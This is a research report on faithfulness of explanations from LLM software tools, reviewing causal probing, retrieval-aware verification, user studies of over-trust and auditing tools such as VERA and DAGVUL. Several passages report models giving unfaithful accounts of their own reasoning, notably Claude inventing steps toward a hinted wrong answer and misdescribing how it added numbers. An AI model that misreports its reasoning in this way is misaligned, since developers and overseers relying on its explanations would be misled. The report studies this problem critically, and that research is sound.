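# Causal Probing and Retrieval-Aware Verification of Explanations from AI Software Tools

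## What it means for a coding tool's explanation to be faithful

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text and code to continue a text piece by piece. Software teams now use tools built on LLMs at most stages of their work. These tools recommend whether to accept a proposed code change, label functions as safe or vulnerable, write code from plain-language descriptions, and write tests for that code. Many of them also explain their results, and developers use the explanations to decide whether to act on the results. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what actually produced the model's output, so a fluent, sensible explanation can still be unfaithful. *From Black-Box to Glass-Box* (Le and Le, 2026) proposes two remedies for safety-critical software: causal probing, which alters a model's internal state to see what its output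 depends on, and retrieval-aware verification, which checks the documents that a tool fetched and cited.

NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* applies the term "safety-critical" to anything that could lead to severe injury, major damage or mission failure if people build it badly or leave its faults uncorrected. Software qualifies if it contributes to a hazardous condition, controls or mitigates one, controls safety-critical functions, mitigates damage after a hazardous event, or detects and corrects a potentially hazardous state. NASA wrote the standard for its own projects, but car brake software would plainly qualify. LLM tools are already moving into this kind of engineering. *Culture Clashes* (2026), a paper from the engineering society SAE, describes them as attractive for almost every task in building safety-critical systems, but prone to error. Vitale, Nguyen and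 colleagues (2025), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, name the models' opacity as a major barrier to adoption in such domains.

### The forms an explanation takes

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. A model can also answer first and then write its reasons. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, expresses the two orders as probabilities. Let x be the input and y the answer. A model that explains afterwards draws y from p(y | x) and then an explanation z from p(z | x, y). A model that writes a chain of thought r draws r from p(r | x) and then y from p(y | x, r).

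Reasons that a model writes after its verdict cannot have caused that verdict. A chain of thought written before the verdict could have, because the model processes that text when it produces the verdict. But the verdict may not depend on the chain of thought, which may only justify a conclusion the model reached in some other way.

Highlights mark the parts of the input that supposedly mattered most. Researchers usually calculate them, for instance by deleting one word at a time and measuring how much the output changes. For a user study, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, built a code-review system that instead asks the model to choose the highlights. A first prompt asks the model to accept or reject a change and list its reasons. A second prompt asks it to explain that feedback further and highlight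 the relevant code. Gao and colleagues describe the highlights as the fragments that most strongly influence the decision, but the model produces them after the decision, as part of its explanation, and neither prompt measures influence.

Some tools also cite documents, such as a company's coding rules or an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness. These tools usually use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component fetches documents that look relevant and adds their text to the prompt. *LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems* (2026) describes a case in which retrieval produces a shortlist of candidate signals and a model then identifies the vehicle-network messages that a piece of source code uses. At best, a citation shows that a document was in the prompt, and the model might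 have given the same answer without it.

### What happens between the prompt and the verdict

A model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) describes how a mechanism called attention combines information from different tokens, giving some more weight than others. The vector that the model computes for a token at a given layer is called an activation. The four models studied in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026) are small by current standards and have 28 or 32 layers each. A model with 32 layers computes 16,000 activations for a 500-token prompt before it produces the first word of its answer.

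The verdict comes from these activations, but a developer who reads the explanation sees none of them. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model also lacks access to information about how it made its prediction, and that it generates its explanation by the same process as the prediction. They add that asking for an explanation can change the decision.

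### Three properties that come apart

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Researchers measure it by asking people for ratings or by comparing the explanation with one that a person wrote. The result depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that medical terminology may persuade a layperson where a doctor would notice the flawed reasoning. Trust in a tool and agreement with its recommendations also measure how readers respond. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, 34 participants reviewed code changes with three versions of a tool. Trust was highest, at 3.99 out of 5, when the tool showed both review comments and inline explanations, and lowest when it showed only a verdict. Agreement was highest, at 89.22%, when the tool showed review comments without inline explanations, so participants did not agree most often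 with the version they trusted most.

An explanation is correct if what it says about the code is true, whatever the model relied on. In *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026), two reviewers compared explanations with the visible code and rated almost all of those from GPT-5.4 as correct. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) uses programs with known bugs, and a second model judges whether each explanation matches the recorded type of bug and its symptoms.

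A coding tool can reach a correct verdict but explain it incorrectly. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly labelled a function vulnerable. A call to strncpy read beyond the bounds of its data, but the model's report attributed the vulnerability to a call to sprintf and described the use of strncpy as good practice. A developer who trusted the report would probably have repaired the wrong line. The problem is common enough that *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) presents a tool for auditing the reasoning separately from the verdict.

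Faithfulness, the third property, concerns the model. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) makes the definition testable by measuring the difference between the set of input concepts that the explanation implies were influential and the set that actually were. The second set is hard to obtain. Nobody can observe a model's actual reasoning directly, as Sun notes, so every measure of faithfulness is a proxy that rests on assumptions.

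The word "faithful" has other uses, which cause confusion. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) separates faithfulness to the model's decision process from faithfulness to the user's input, as when a summary is faithful to the article it summarises. Xu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use the single term "semantic faithfulness" for two requirements. They ask that a coding tool's justification of its code reflect the system's internal process and also be checkable against the program. An explanation can meet one of these requirements and fail the other.

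Any of the three properties can occur alone. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case of plausibility alone. Researchers gave the company's model Claude a hard mathematics problem with a wrong hint, and found that it worked backwards, inventing steps that led to the hinted answer. The steps looked like a derivation, but at least one had to be false because the answer was wrong, and the model had not used them to reach that answer.

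An explanation can be correct without being convincing or faithful. Suppose a crude detector flags every call to the copying function memcpy and prints "The source is larger than the destination" each time. The message is sometimes true, but the detector never compares the sizes, and a developer who has seen it on dozens of harmless calls will not believe it.

An explanation can also be faithful without being correct or convincing. Abdelsalam and colleagues found that models often follow a misleading comment or function name instead of the code. Suppose such a model writes, "This function counts odd numbers, because its comment says so", when the code counts even ones. The explanation is faithful because it gives the real source of the model's answer, but it is false about the program, and few programmers would accept it as a reason.

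Users of coding tools should worry most about explanations that are plausible and correct but not faithful. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. That method is correct, and the explanation is plausible. But the researchers found that the model had used two parallel paths, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit. Checking the explanation against the rules of arithmetic would not have revealed this. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train LLMs leads to an emphasis on plausible explanations over faithful ones.

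### An invented example: the brake controller

The following case is invented. A car's brake controller receives messages over the vehicle's network, and this function copies each one into a buffer of eight bytes:

```c
void on_brake_message(const uint8_t *msg, size_t len)
{
    uint8_t frame[8];
    /* TODO: unsafe */
    memcpy(frame, msg, len);
    apply_brake_request(frame);
}
```

A review tool reads the function, and its search component fetches a rule from the company's coding standard: "Check the length of received data before copying it." The tool then reports an out-of-bounds write, gives as its reason that the function never checks the message's length, and cites the rule.

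The report is correct, because memcpy writes past the end of the buffer if a message is longer than eight bytes. MITRE's *CWE-787*, the catalogue entry for this weakness, lists corrupted memory, crashes and execution of an attacker's code among the possible consequences. The rule is also realistic, since NASA requires safety-critical software to check the integrity of its inputs and detect inadvertent changes to memory.

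The model may have reached its verdict by detecting the missing check, as the report implies. The comment "TODO: unsafe" may have been enough, in which case the model would have flagged any function that contained it. Or the retrieved rule may have caused the verdict, because a warning about unchecked lengths in the prompt makes a finding about unchecked lengths more likely. The tool could print an identical report in all three cases.

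The two tools will behave differently on other functions. A tool that depends on the comment will miss the same defect wherever no programmer left a warning, and will raise false alarms wherever someone fixed the code but forgot to delete the comment. A tool that depends on the rule needs its search component to find that rule, and may miss the defect if the search returns a rule about naming variables instead. An engineer deciding how far to rely on the tool needs to know which kind it is, and cannot learn this from one correct report.

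The agreement between the explanation and the verdict also does not show which of the three causes produced the verdict. When a model writes its reasons after the verdict, it is continuing text that already contains the verdict, so the reasons will probably fit whatever the cause was. Agreement is therefore about equally likely under all three causes and leaves the odds between them roughly unchanged. Inspecting the code does not help either, because the length check is missing in all three cases.

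Changing one of the three suspected causes and then doing a second run separates them. The table shows what to expect if exactly one is responsible.

| Cause of the verdict | Delete the comment | Remove the rule from the prompt | Add a length check, keep the comment and rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The missing check | Defect still reported | Defect still reported | Report disappears |
| The comment | Report disappears | Defect still reported | False alarm |
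| The retrieved rule | Defect still reported | Report disappears | False alarm |

The comment and the missing check may each be enough to produce the report. Deleting only the comment would then change nothing, which would wrongly suggest that it had no influence. The same model can also give different outputs for the same prompt, as Herrewijnen and colleagues stress, so a single pair of runs is weak evidence.

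Researchers can also make the change inside the model. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state where Dallas is located and found internal signals for Texas on the way to the answer, Austin. Those signals could have been a by-product, so the researchers replaced them with the signals for California. The answer changed to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model was using that step. For the brake controller, the equivalent would be to find where the activations encode that the length is unchecked, alter only that, and see whether the model still reports an out-of-bounds write.

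## Where the two remedies were proposed, and the evidence of a gap

Changing the model's activations would be causal probing, and removing the retrieved rule from the prompt is a simple form of retrieval-aware verification. Le and Le proposed the two remedies in a systematic mapping study, a review in which researchers collect the publications on a subject, sort them into categories and count them to see where work is missing. None of the research teams Le and Le reviewed had fully checked whether its explanations were faithful, and most had not checked at all.

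### The count

On 15 January 2026 Le and Le searched IEEE Xplore, Scopus and ScienceDirect for work from 2019 to 2025, using terms for both explainability and software engineering. The searches returned 126 records. They removed 20 duplicates, rejected 30 papers on the title or abstract and 17 after reading the full text, and kept 59.

Le and Le then coded each study "yes", "partial" or "no" for whether its researchers had validated faithfulness. A "yes" required full causal validation rather than evidence from a proxy. To check the coding, more than one person coded a fifth of the studies, about 12 papers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That figure is high, but with so few papers a handful of disagreements would have lowered it a good deal. Le and Le give no separate figure for the faithfulness question.

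| Type of model studied | Studies | Fully validated | Partly validated | Not validated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 37 | 0 | 4 (11%) | 33 |
| Other machine learning | 22 | 0 | 12 (55%) | 10 |
| All | 59 | 0 | 16 (27%) | 43 |

Le and Le count any pre-trained model built on the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, as a language model. This includes older models such as BERT, which classify text and do not write explanations. One of the four partly validated studies concerns a BERT vulnerability detector. Its developers explained it with SHAP, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Only the other three studies concern explanations in words. One covers a tool that classifies software requirements, and the other two cover tools that use RAG, one for code review and one for writing secure code.

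### What Le and Le propose

Le and Le list six gaps in a table, with an impact and a proposed direction for each. For the gap "Unverified faithfulness", they give the impact as "Over-trust and unsafe decisions" and the direction as "Causal probing and RAG-aware verification". They assign this gap to "Safety-critical SE" (software engineering).

They do not define RAG-aware verification or describe a procedure for it. The closest they come is listing the records that a certifiable tool should keep, including the sources that the search component returned, their ranks and snapshots of them. An auditor could use such a log to see which documents the search returned, but not whether those documents supported or influenced the verdict.

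Le and Le mention causal probing once more in the research agenda, where they ask researchers to build faithfulness into tools through "perturbation analysis, causal probing, and static-dynamic reasoning". Perturbation analysis usually means changing the input and observing the output, such as by deleting the comment from the brake controller. Since Le and Le list causal probing separately, they presumably mean it in its usual sense. But they do not specify which activations to alter, how large an effect would count, or what result would show that an explanation is unfaithful.

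The agenda ends with a pipeline for producing evidence that a certifier could use. Le and Le call it a "conceptual blueprint" and add that nobody has validated it as a certification process. An engineer who wanted to apply either remedy would therefore have to find the method elsewhere.

### How much the count can show

Le and Le required each study to use an AI model, address explainability explicitly and concern something that software developers produce, such as code or tests. They seem to have applied these criteria loosely. Six of the 37 language-model studies are reviews, including a survey of fault localisation and a literature review on code generation. A review has no explanations of its own to validate, so it would almost certainly have been marked "no". Excluding the six changes the result only slightly, from 4 of 37 (11%) to 4 of 31 (13%).

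A bigger problem is that both groups include studies that have little to do with coding tools. The language-model group includes systems for answering questions about financial tables, checking facts and classifying marketing text. The other group includes systems for monitoring oil wells, managing medical-imaging models and controlling a nuclear plant, and Le and Le coded all three as partly validated. The difference between 11% and 55% therefore reflects the tasks as well as the models.

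The smallest subgroups support almost no conclusion. Le and Le found partial validation in two of four RAG studies, one of three chain-of-thought studies, none of three studies of tools that combine several models, and none of three studies that probed a model's internals. They take this to confirm that the risks persist across all four approaches. Even if half of all probing studies validated faithfulness, a sample of three would include none of them one time in eight.

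The search may also have missed the most relevant work. None of the search strings contained "faithfulness", "causal" or "probing", and most required a general term such as "explainable AI" or "interpretability" together with a software-engineering term. Le and Le also accepted only peer-reviewed papers, although interpretability researchers often publish first as preprints. Such a search could easily miss an experiment on how a model represents variable types. The zero in the table is therefore good evidence about the software-engineering literature that Le and Le sampled, but much weaker evidence that nobody has run the tests.

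A larger review supports the same conclusion. In *A Systematic Literature Review on Explainability for ML/DL-based Software Engineering*, Cao, Sun and colleagues (2025) narrowed 92,783 records from seven databases to 108 studies, published in 27 leading conferences and journals between 2012 and 2024. Nearly a third of the research teams had evaluated their explanations only with anecdotes or user studies. The teams that used metrics had not agreed on a common set.

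In their review, Cao and colleagues use "correctness" to mean faithfulness, or how closely an explanation matches the model's behaviour. They use "coherence" to mean how well an explanation fits existing knowledge and beliefs, which they measure, for instance, by comparing it with a reference answer. Their list of the main metrics cites eight studies under correctness and 20 under coherence. Both numbers are minimums because the list omits metrics that only one study used, but researchers appear to compare explanations with what people already believe more often than with the model.

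Some of the eight used weak tests. For example, one metric measures how similarly two explanation methods rank the parts of the input, but two methods can agree and both be wrong about the model.

Cao and colleagues did not grade every study for faithfulness, and much of the work they reviewed concerns older models that predict bugs, so their review cannot confirm the figure of 4 in 37 for language models. But the review does make it unlikely that the general neglect of faithfulness is an accident of Le and Le's small sample.

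### Whether explanations lead developers to over-trust a tool

Le and Le's table also lists a consequence, over-trust, which is trust that exceeds a tool's reliability. They did not measure it, and they concede elsewhere that, without long-term studies, it is unclear whether explanations reduce risk or create false confidence. Research on the subject is thin. For *Mapping the Trust Terrain*, Khati, Liu and colleagues (2025) screened 4,472 papers and kept only 18 about trust in LLMs for software engineering. They report that researchers define trust loosely and measure it inconsistently.

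Trust ratings alone cannot reveal over-trust, because high trust in a reliable tool is reasonable. An experiment has to include wrong advice and record whether people accept it.

In the code-review experiment by Gao and colleagues, each participant judged nine changes to Python programs, three with each of the tool's three versions. About half of the participants were working developers. All nine recommendations matched what the project had decided, so a participant who always followed the tool would have scored 100%.

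| What the tool showed | Mean trust (out of 5) | Agreement with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict, review comments and inline explanations | 3.99 | 77.45% |
| Verdict and review comments | 3.77 | 89.22% |
| Verdict only | 3.41 | 66.67% |

After Gao and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, two differences remained significant. Compared with the bare verdict, participants trusted the fullest version more and agreed more often with the version that added only review comments. The two versions with explanations did not differ reliably from each other on either measure, so the apparent difference in their effects on trust and agreement may be due to chance. A flaw in the randomisation also paired some code changes with some versions too often.

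Since agreement was always right in this experiment, the review comments probably improved decisions, but they might have been just as persuasive in support of a wrong recommendation. One hint that detail can encourage scrutiny is that every written remark that disagreed with or doubted the model's reasoning came from participants using the fullest version.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) did include wrong outputs. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. The study gave 86 Python programmers ten tasks each, in which they judged whether an LLM's assertion correctly described what a function returns. They recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases, at roughly 4 out of 5. For a function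 that returned the elements two lists have in common, 92% of participants accepted the correct assertion, but only 10% noticed that the incorrect one could fail when a list contained duplicates.

Some assertions came with a plain-language comment explaining them. Comments that matched the assertion exactly did not significantly improve accuracy over no comment. Comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions made participants significantly less accurate than exact comments did. Accuracy was 54.3% with incomplete comments and 62.7% with none, a difference Kaufman and colleagues treat as anecdotal. Yet confidence was significantly higher with the incomplete comments, at 4.25 compared with 3.99.

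This is the clearest sign of over-trust among programmers in these experiments. But the comments described what the assertion checks, not why the model wrote it. The harm came from incomplete explanations of the program, which is a failure of explanation correctness. In addition, most of the material came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes, though those mistakes would not necessarily be easier to notice.

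Better explanations can improve a developer's work without changing trust. In *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings*, Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) studied a tool in which a static analyser, a program that inspects code with fixed rules, finds possible vulnerabilities and an LLM only explains them. Their 24 participants used two versions of the tool. In the newer one, the LLM must read the project's code and the rule that triggered the warning before it writes anything. With this version, the odds that a participant proposed a correct fix were 2.6 times higher and the average usability score rose from 77.3 to 85.0 out of 100, but trust did not change. In interviews, participants said they based their trust on their own reading of the code.

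In the experiment, Johnson and colleagues detected no difference in how well the newer and older versions helped people distinguish real vulnerabilities from false alarms, but they call the result uninformative and do not claim that the versions are equally good. An earlier study of theirs was also inconclusive on this point. Of its 20 participants, 13 preferred an LLM's explanations to a standard analyser's, but neither tool made participants significantly more accurate. The prototype also sometimes explained a false alarm as if it were a real vulnerability, which could lead a developer to believe a wrong verdict.

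Experiments outside software also give mixed results. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 people with a high-school education problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers from a model, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for judging them correctly. The paper reports overall accuracy and the share of right answers that people accepted, and the share of wrong answers accepted can be calculated from those two figures.

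| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's chain of thought | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. Their numbers only partly support this, because both kinds of explanation raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by two to five, so participants became slightly better at telling them apart. With 25 people in each group, differences of a few points could easily be chance. Arguments both for and against an answer look more promising, because acceptance rose for right answers and fell for wrong ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*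 (2026), another experiment outside software, people overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within what chance could produce.

None of these experiments isolated faithfulness. Johnson and colleagues' experiment comes closest because the newer version gives the model access to the rule behind the verdict, but the two versions also differed in several other ways. Palod and colleagues cite earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people shown each answer in isolation trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as those with genuine ones, which is not surprising because readers see only the text.

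If unfaithful explanations cause over-trust, the effect should appear when developers generalise from one verdict to the next. A developer who believes that the brake-controller tool detects missing length checks, when its verdict depends on the warning comment, may assume another function is safe because the tool did not flag it. Researchers could test for this by showing developers faithful or unfaithful explanations of a tool's past verdicts and asking them to predict its verdicts on new code.

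## Checking explanations against the program

Researchers can check whether an explanation is true of the program without access to the model, as long as they have something reliable to compare the explanation with. Lu and colleagues used root causes that people had verified. VERA, the auditing tool presented in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, uses the source code itself. For systems that make sequences of decisions, a mathematical model of the environment can serve the same purpose.

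### Comparing explanations with known root causes

Lu and colleagues began with publicly reported vulnerabilities. For each one, GPT-5 combined the public description, the code change that fixed it and the developers' discussion into a statement of the root cause. Two of the researchers then worked out the causes of 100 vulnerabilities without seeing GPT-5's statements, and reached the same conclusion as GPT-5 every time. Adding 14 cases that people had settled after GPT-5 left them unresolved brought the total to 114 verified vulnerabilities. Each was paired with its patched version, giving 228 samples.

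Ten models, ranging from Llama 3.2 3B to Grok-4, examined every sample twice, once without a hint and once with the type of weakness named in the prompt. GPT-5 then judged whether each stated root cause matched the verified one. Of 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) came with a root cause that did not match the verified one. This share was 34.6% without the hint and 26.1% with it.

Experts checked 400 of GPT-5's judgements and found errors in 9% of the mismatches and 1.5% of the matches, so its average accuracy was 94.75%. If the same error rates hold for the correct verdicts, the true figure is about 29%, so GPT-5's errors cannot explain the result.

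The models' weakness explains part of the mismatch. They got 52.5% of 4,560 verdicts right on a test where half the samples were vulnerable, which is barely better than chance. Many of the correct verdicts must have been lucky guesses, which usually come with wrong reasons. But Grok-4, one of the stronger models, had a mismatch rate of 30.5% without the hint.

The 30.3% may also understate the problem for developers. Only 2,280 of the outputs concerned vulnerable code, so the 2,394 correct verdicts must include some "safe" verdicts on patched code. Developers act on reports of vulnerabilities, and the share of those with a wrong root cause could be higher. Without the hint, Llama 3.1 8B flagged more than 80% of the vulnerable samples but gave the right root cause for fewer than 10%.

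An explanation that doesn't match the documented defect can still be true, because a function can contain two defects. *DREA* (2026), which scores explanations in a similar way, deliberately counts a plausible vulnerability as wrong if it differs from the documented one.

Lu and colleagues sorted the flawed explanations into 12 failure modes. Most were misreadings of the code, such as losing track of a value as it passes between functions, or logical errors, such as ignoring an existing check that refutes the conclusion. Inventing variables or function calls was less common. If the verdict was correct but the root cause was wrong, as in the strncpy case described earlier, Lu and colleagues counted it as a missed vulnerability.

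*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) found fewer misreadings. Liu and Gao labelled 1,257 claims that one DeepSeek model made while reasoning about short Python programs, and none of the 337 claims about program structure was wrong. When the same model audited 30 pairs of C and C++ functions, its local claims were almost always correct, and its errors were omissions and poor judgements. Easier material probably accounts for much of the difference. An auditor that only verifies each sentence would still pass an explanation whose sentences are all true but which omits the important line of code.

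### DAGVUL

Lu and colleagues' remedy, DAGVUL, trains a model to write its analysis as a directed acyclic graph, a set of steps linked by arrows that never loop back. The graph starts from literal facts about the code, such as the size of a buffer. Each later step must cite the steps it depends on, and the graph must end with a verdict that the code is either vulnerable or safe.

The model first learns from 8,157 example graphs. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for graphs in which every path reaches a conclusion, and for conclusions that a second model, DeepSeek-R1, judges to match the known answer.

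Lu and colleagues tested DAGVUL on 114 samples from another dataset. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of reported vulnerabilities that are real with the share of real ones that the model finds. A real vulnerability counts as found only if the model gives the right root cause.

| System | No hint | Weakness type given |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, simple prompt | 53.91% | 58.54% |
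| Qwen3-8B with DAGVUL | 70.97% | 77.50% |
| Llama3.1-Nemo-8B, simple prompt | 38.71% | 53.66% |
| Llama3.1-Nemo-8B with DAGVUL | 61.05% | 78.90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, best prompting method | 74.58% | 76.11% |

These gains are large for small models, but for Qwen3-8B without a hint they came mostly from fewer false reports, and the model still failed to find and correctly explain 42% of the real vulnerabilities. In an exploratory test without hints, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex scored 78.48% and 81.40% after searching the surrounding code. Access to the whole project may therefore help a capable model as much as DAGVUL's training helps a small one.

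### Checking each claim against the code

In ordinary use nobody knows the root cause in advance, so VERA works from the code alone. Its developers began with a manual audit, in which two security experts read four models' explanations for 64 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions. All the vulnerabilities were use-after-free errors, where a program uses memory it has already released.

The models' verdicts were correct 46% to 60% of the time, but the models identified the right type of weakness in only 3% to 16% of cases. Between 19% and 34% of the explanations relied on claims about other code that the experts could not verify from what the model had been given. Claude Sonnet 5 cited outside knowledge, such as earlier vulnerability reports, in 44% of its explanations, and 61% of those claims were wrong. The other three models almost never cited outside knowledge. According to the paper's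 abstract, about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but the results table does not support a claim that broad.

VERA replaces the prose with a structured record. It treats each piece of memory as unallocated, allocated or freed, so a use-after-free error is any access to freed memory. The model must list the relevant pointers (variables that hold memory addresses) and operations, trace each state change along each path through the function, assess each type of weakness, and give a verdict.

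The paper illustrates this with a function that removes an entry from a cache. A shortened version looks like this:

```c
entry_t *e = cache_lookup(cache, key);
cache_remove(cache, key);    /* outdated comment: removes e */
if (--e->refs == 0) {
    free(e->name);
    free(e);
}
audit_log(e->name);
```

The function cache_remove deletes the key from an index but frees no memory. If no other part of the program refers to the entry, the next lines free its name and then the entry itself. The real error is that the call to audit_log then reads the name from freed memory.

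The model correctly reports a use-after-free error. But its explanation relies on the outdated comment that cache_remove frees the entry, so it puts the error one line later, where the program reads e->refs. A developer who followed it might rearrange those two lines and leave the faulty audit_log call in place. A second model, asked to judge the explanation, also relied on the comment.

In the structured record, the mistake appears as an entry in which cache_remove changes e from allocated to freed. VERA extracts the operations from the source code and finds that the record omits both calls to free and the read in audit_log. Another check rejects this state change because nothing in the code shows cache_remove freeing anything. A model-based check flags the same claim as an unsupported assumption. The check on the verdict would presumably pass, since a use-after-free error follows from what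 the model wrote.

### How well VERA's checks work

VERA has eight checks. Five use fixed rules. A sixth uses both rules and a model to compare the verdict with the rest of the record. The remaining two depend mainly on a model. One looks for unsupported assumptions, and the other checks whether the record tracks aliases, which are different names for the same memory.

VERA's developers tested the checks using mutation testing, a software engineering method in which testers plant faults in a program to see whether its tests detect them. They planted known errors in structured records, for example by deleting a step or reversing a verdict, and measured how often the right check detected them. They also gave the same records to models acting as judges. The table compares VERA with Mistral Large, the judge that found the most errors. Each range covers five types of weakness, and a false alarm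 means that a check fired on an error planted for a different check.

| What the check requires | VERA: errors found | VERA: false alarms | Mistral: errors found | Mistral: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed variables and operations match the code | 53–68% | 0% | 98–100% | 0–2% |
| Every path in the trace appears in the list of paths | 100% | 0% | 99–100% | 9–26% |
| No step relies on code that can never run | 44–91% | 0% | 100% | 15–22% |
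| The trace omits no listed operation | 59–71% | 0% | 94–100% | 0–1% |
| Each change of state follows from an operation | 100% | 1–5% | 100% | 0–1% |
| The verdict agrees with the record | 100% | 0–2% | 89–100% | 14–19% |

The paper's text states that VERA matches or outperforms model judges on all these checks and detects 91.5% of omitted operations. The table contradicts both statements. Mistral found many more missing variables and omitted operations than VERA, with almost no false alarms. VERA compares better with the other two judges. DeepSeek-V3 raised more false alarms than VERA on each of these checks, and GPT-4.1 caught at most half of the planted errors in changes of state. VERA's rules also give the same result on every run.

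The results of the two mainly model-based checks depend heavily on the choice of model. GPT-4.1 caught 20% to 47% of the planted assumptions, while Mistral caught 90% to 100%. For aliases, GPT-4.1 caught 17% to 33% and Mistral caught 50% to 100%.

When VERA's rules found an error in a structured record, a model judging the free-form explanation of the same function reported no error 86.8% of the time. This result is narrower than the paper's best-known claim, that VERA exposes 87% of the reasoning errors that a free-form judge misses. The claim treats everything VERA flags as a real error, even though VERA and the judge checked different texts. The paper's table of agreement also implies a lower figure. Even if every disagreement were a miss by the free-form judge, the miss rate would be 66% with GPT-4.1, 78% with DeepSeek-V3 and 59% with Mistral.

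VERA flagged errors in records with correct verdicts about as often as in records with incorrect ones. For instance, 64% of the first group and 59% of the second failed the check on the verdict. Its developers conclude that models are frequently right for the wrong reasons. But many of the errors may be mistakes in filling out an unfamiliar form, with no effect on the verdict. Tests with planted errors cannot settle this, because they measure which errors VERA catches, not how often the errors it flags in ordinary records affect the verdict.

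### Model checking as a source of right answers

Model checking gives exact answers, but only for systems small enough to describe mathematically. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) applies it to explanations of policies, which are rules that choose an action in each situation. A policy is often a neural network that nobody can read, so some developers ask an LLM to explain its choices afterwards.

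Gross and Spieker describe the environment as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability of every outcome. A program called a model checker then calculates V(s), the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal from state s. It also calculates Q(s, a), the probability of reaching the goal from s if the first action is a and every later action is the best available.

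Suppose a robot on a slippery grid moves right, and an LLM explains that this gave it the best chance of reaching the exit. If Q(s, right) is 0.6 and Q(s, down) is 0.8, the explanation is false, and no person or second model has to judge it.

Gross and Spieker tested models on the facts that an explanation would need, such as which action is best or whether a state is a dead end, rather than grading whole explanations. Across seven puzzles and control tasks, Qwen3.5 passed 85% of the tests, Gemma 4 31B 70%, and Gemma 3 1B 43%, compared with 51% for random answers. Scores varied widely between tasks. Qwen3.5 scored 99% on the river-crossing puzzle with the wolf, goat and cabbage, but only 59% on scheduling jobs of uncertain length, where random answers scored 53%.

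The method could suit a simple controller with a limited number of states, but probably not an ordinary codebase. The tests also concern the best possible behaviour rather than what the policy actually does. An LLM might correctly say that braking was the safest action when the policy braked for an unrelated reason. Gross and Spieker call an explanation "faithful" if it is true of the environment, which this report calls explanation correctness. They acknowledge that passing their tests does not show that an LLM's wording reflects its computation.

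### Language models as judges of reasoning

When no exact answer exists, researchers usually ask another LLM to judge. This works fairly well when the judge has a reliable reference. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a judge with evidence about the known vulnerability agreed with two security experts on 48 of 50 findings. Judges can still be too harsh. In *Solver to System* (2026), which covers code that simulates physical systems, an expert and a judge checked Gemini 2.5 Flash's explanations for ten correct verdicts. The expert found false claims about the code in four explanations, and the judge reported them in six.

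A stronger model is not necessarily a better judge of explanations when it has no reference to compare them with. In *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair*, Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,756 explanations of bug fixes by hand and found 69.3% incorrect, although the explanations came from GPT-4o and CodeLlama 13B, which are now old. Their detector, MetaReJ, prompts the model that wrote an explanation to explain how to fix altered versions of the program, then asks whether those new explanations apply to the original program. Contradictions suggest that the first explanation was wrong. On average, 92% of MetaReJ's warnings were correct, and it found 64% of the incorrect explanations.

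Switching to Claude Opus 4.5 for spotting contradictions made results worse for all three repair systems. On the best system, the correlation between MetaReJ's warnings and the human labels fell from 0.43 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. MetaReJ also misses mistakes that a model justifies consistently.

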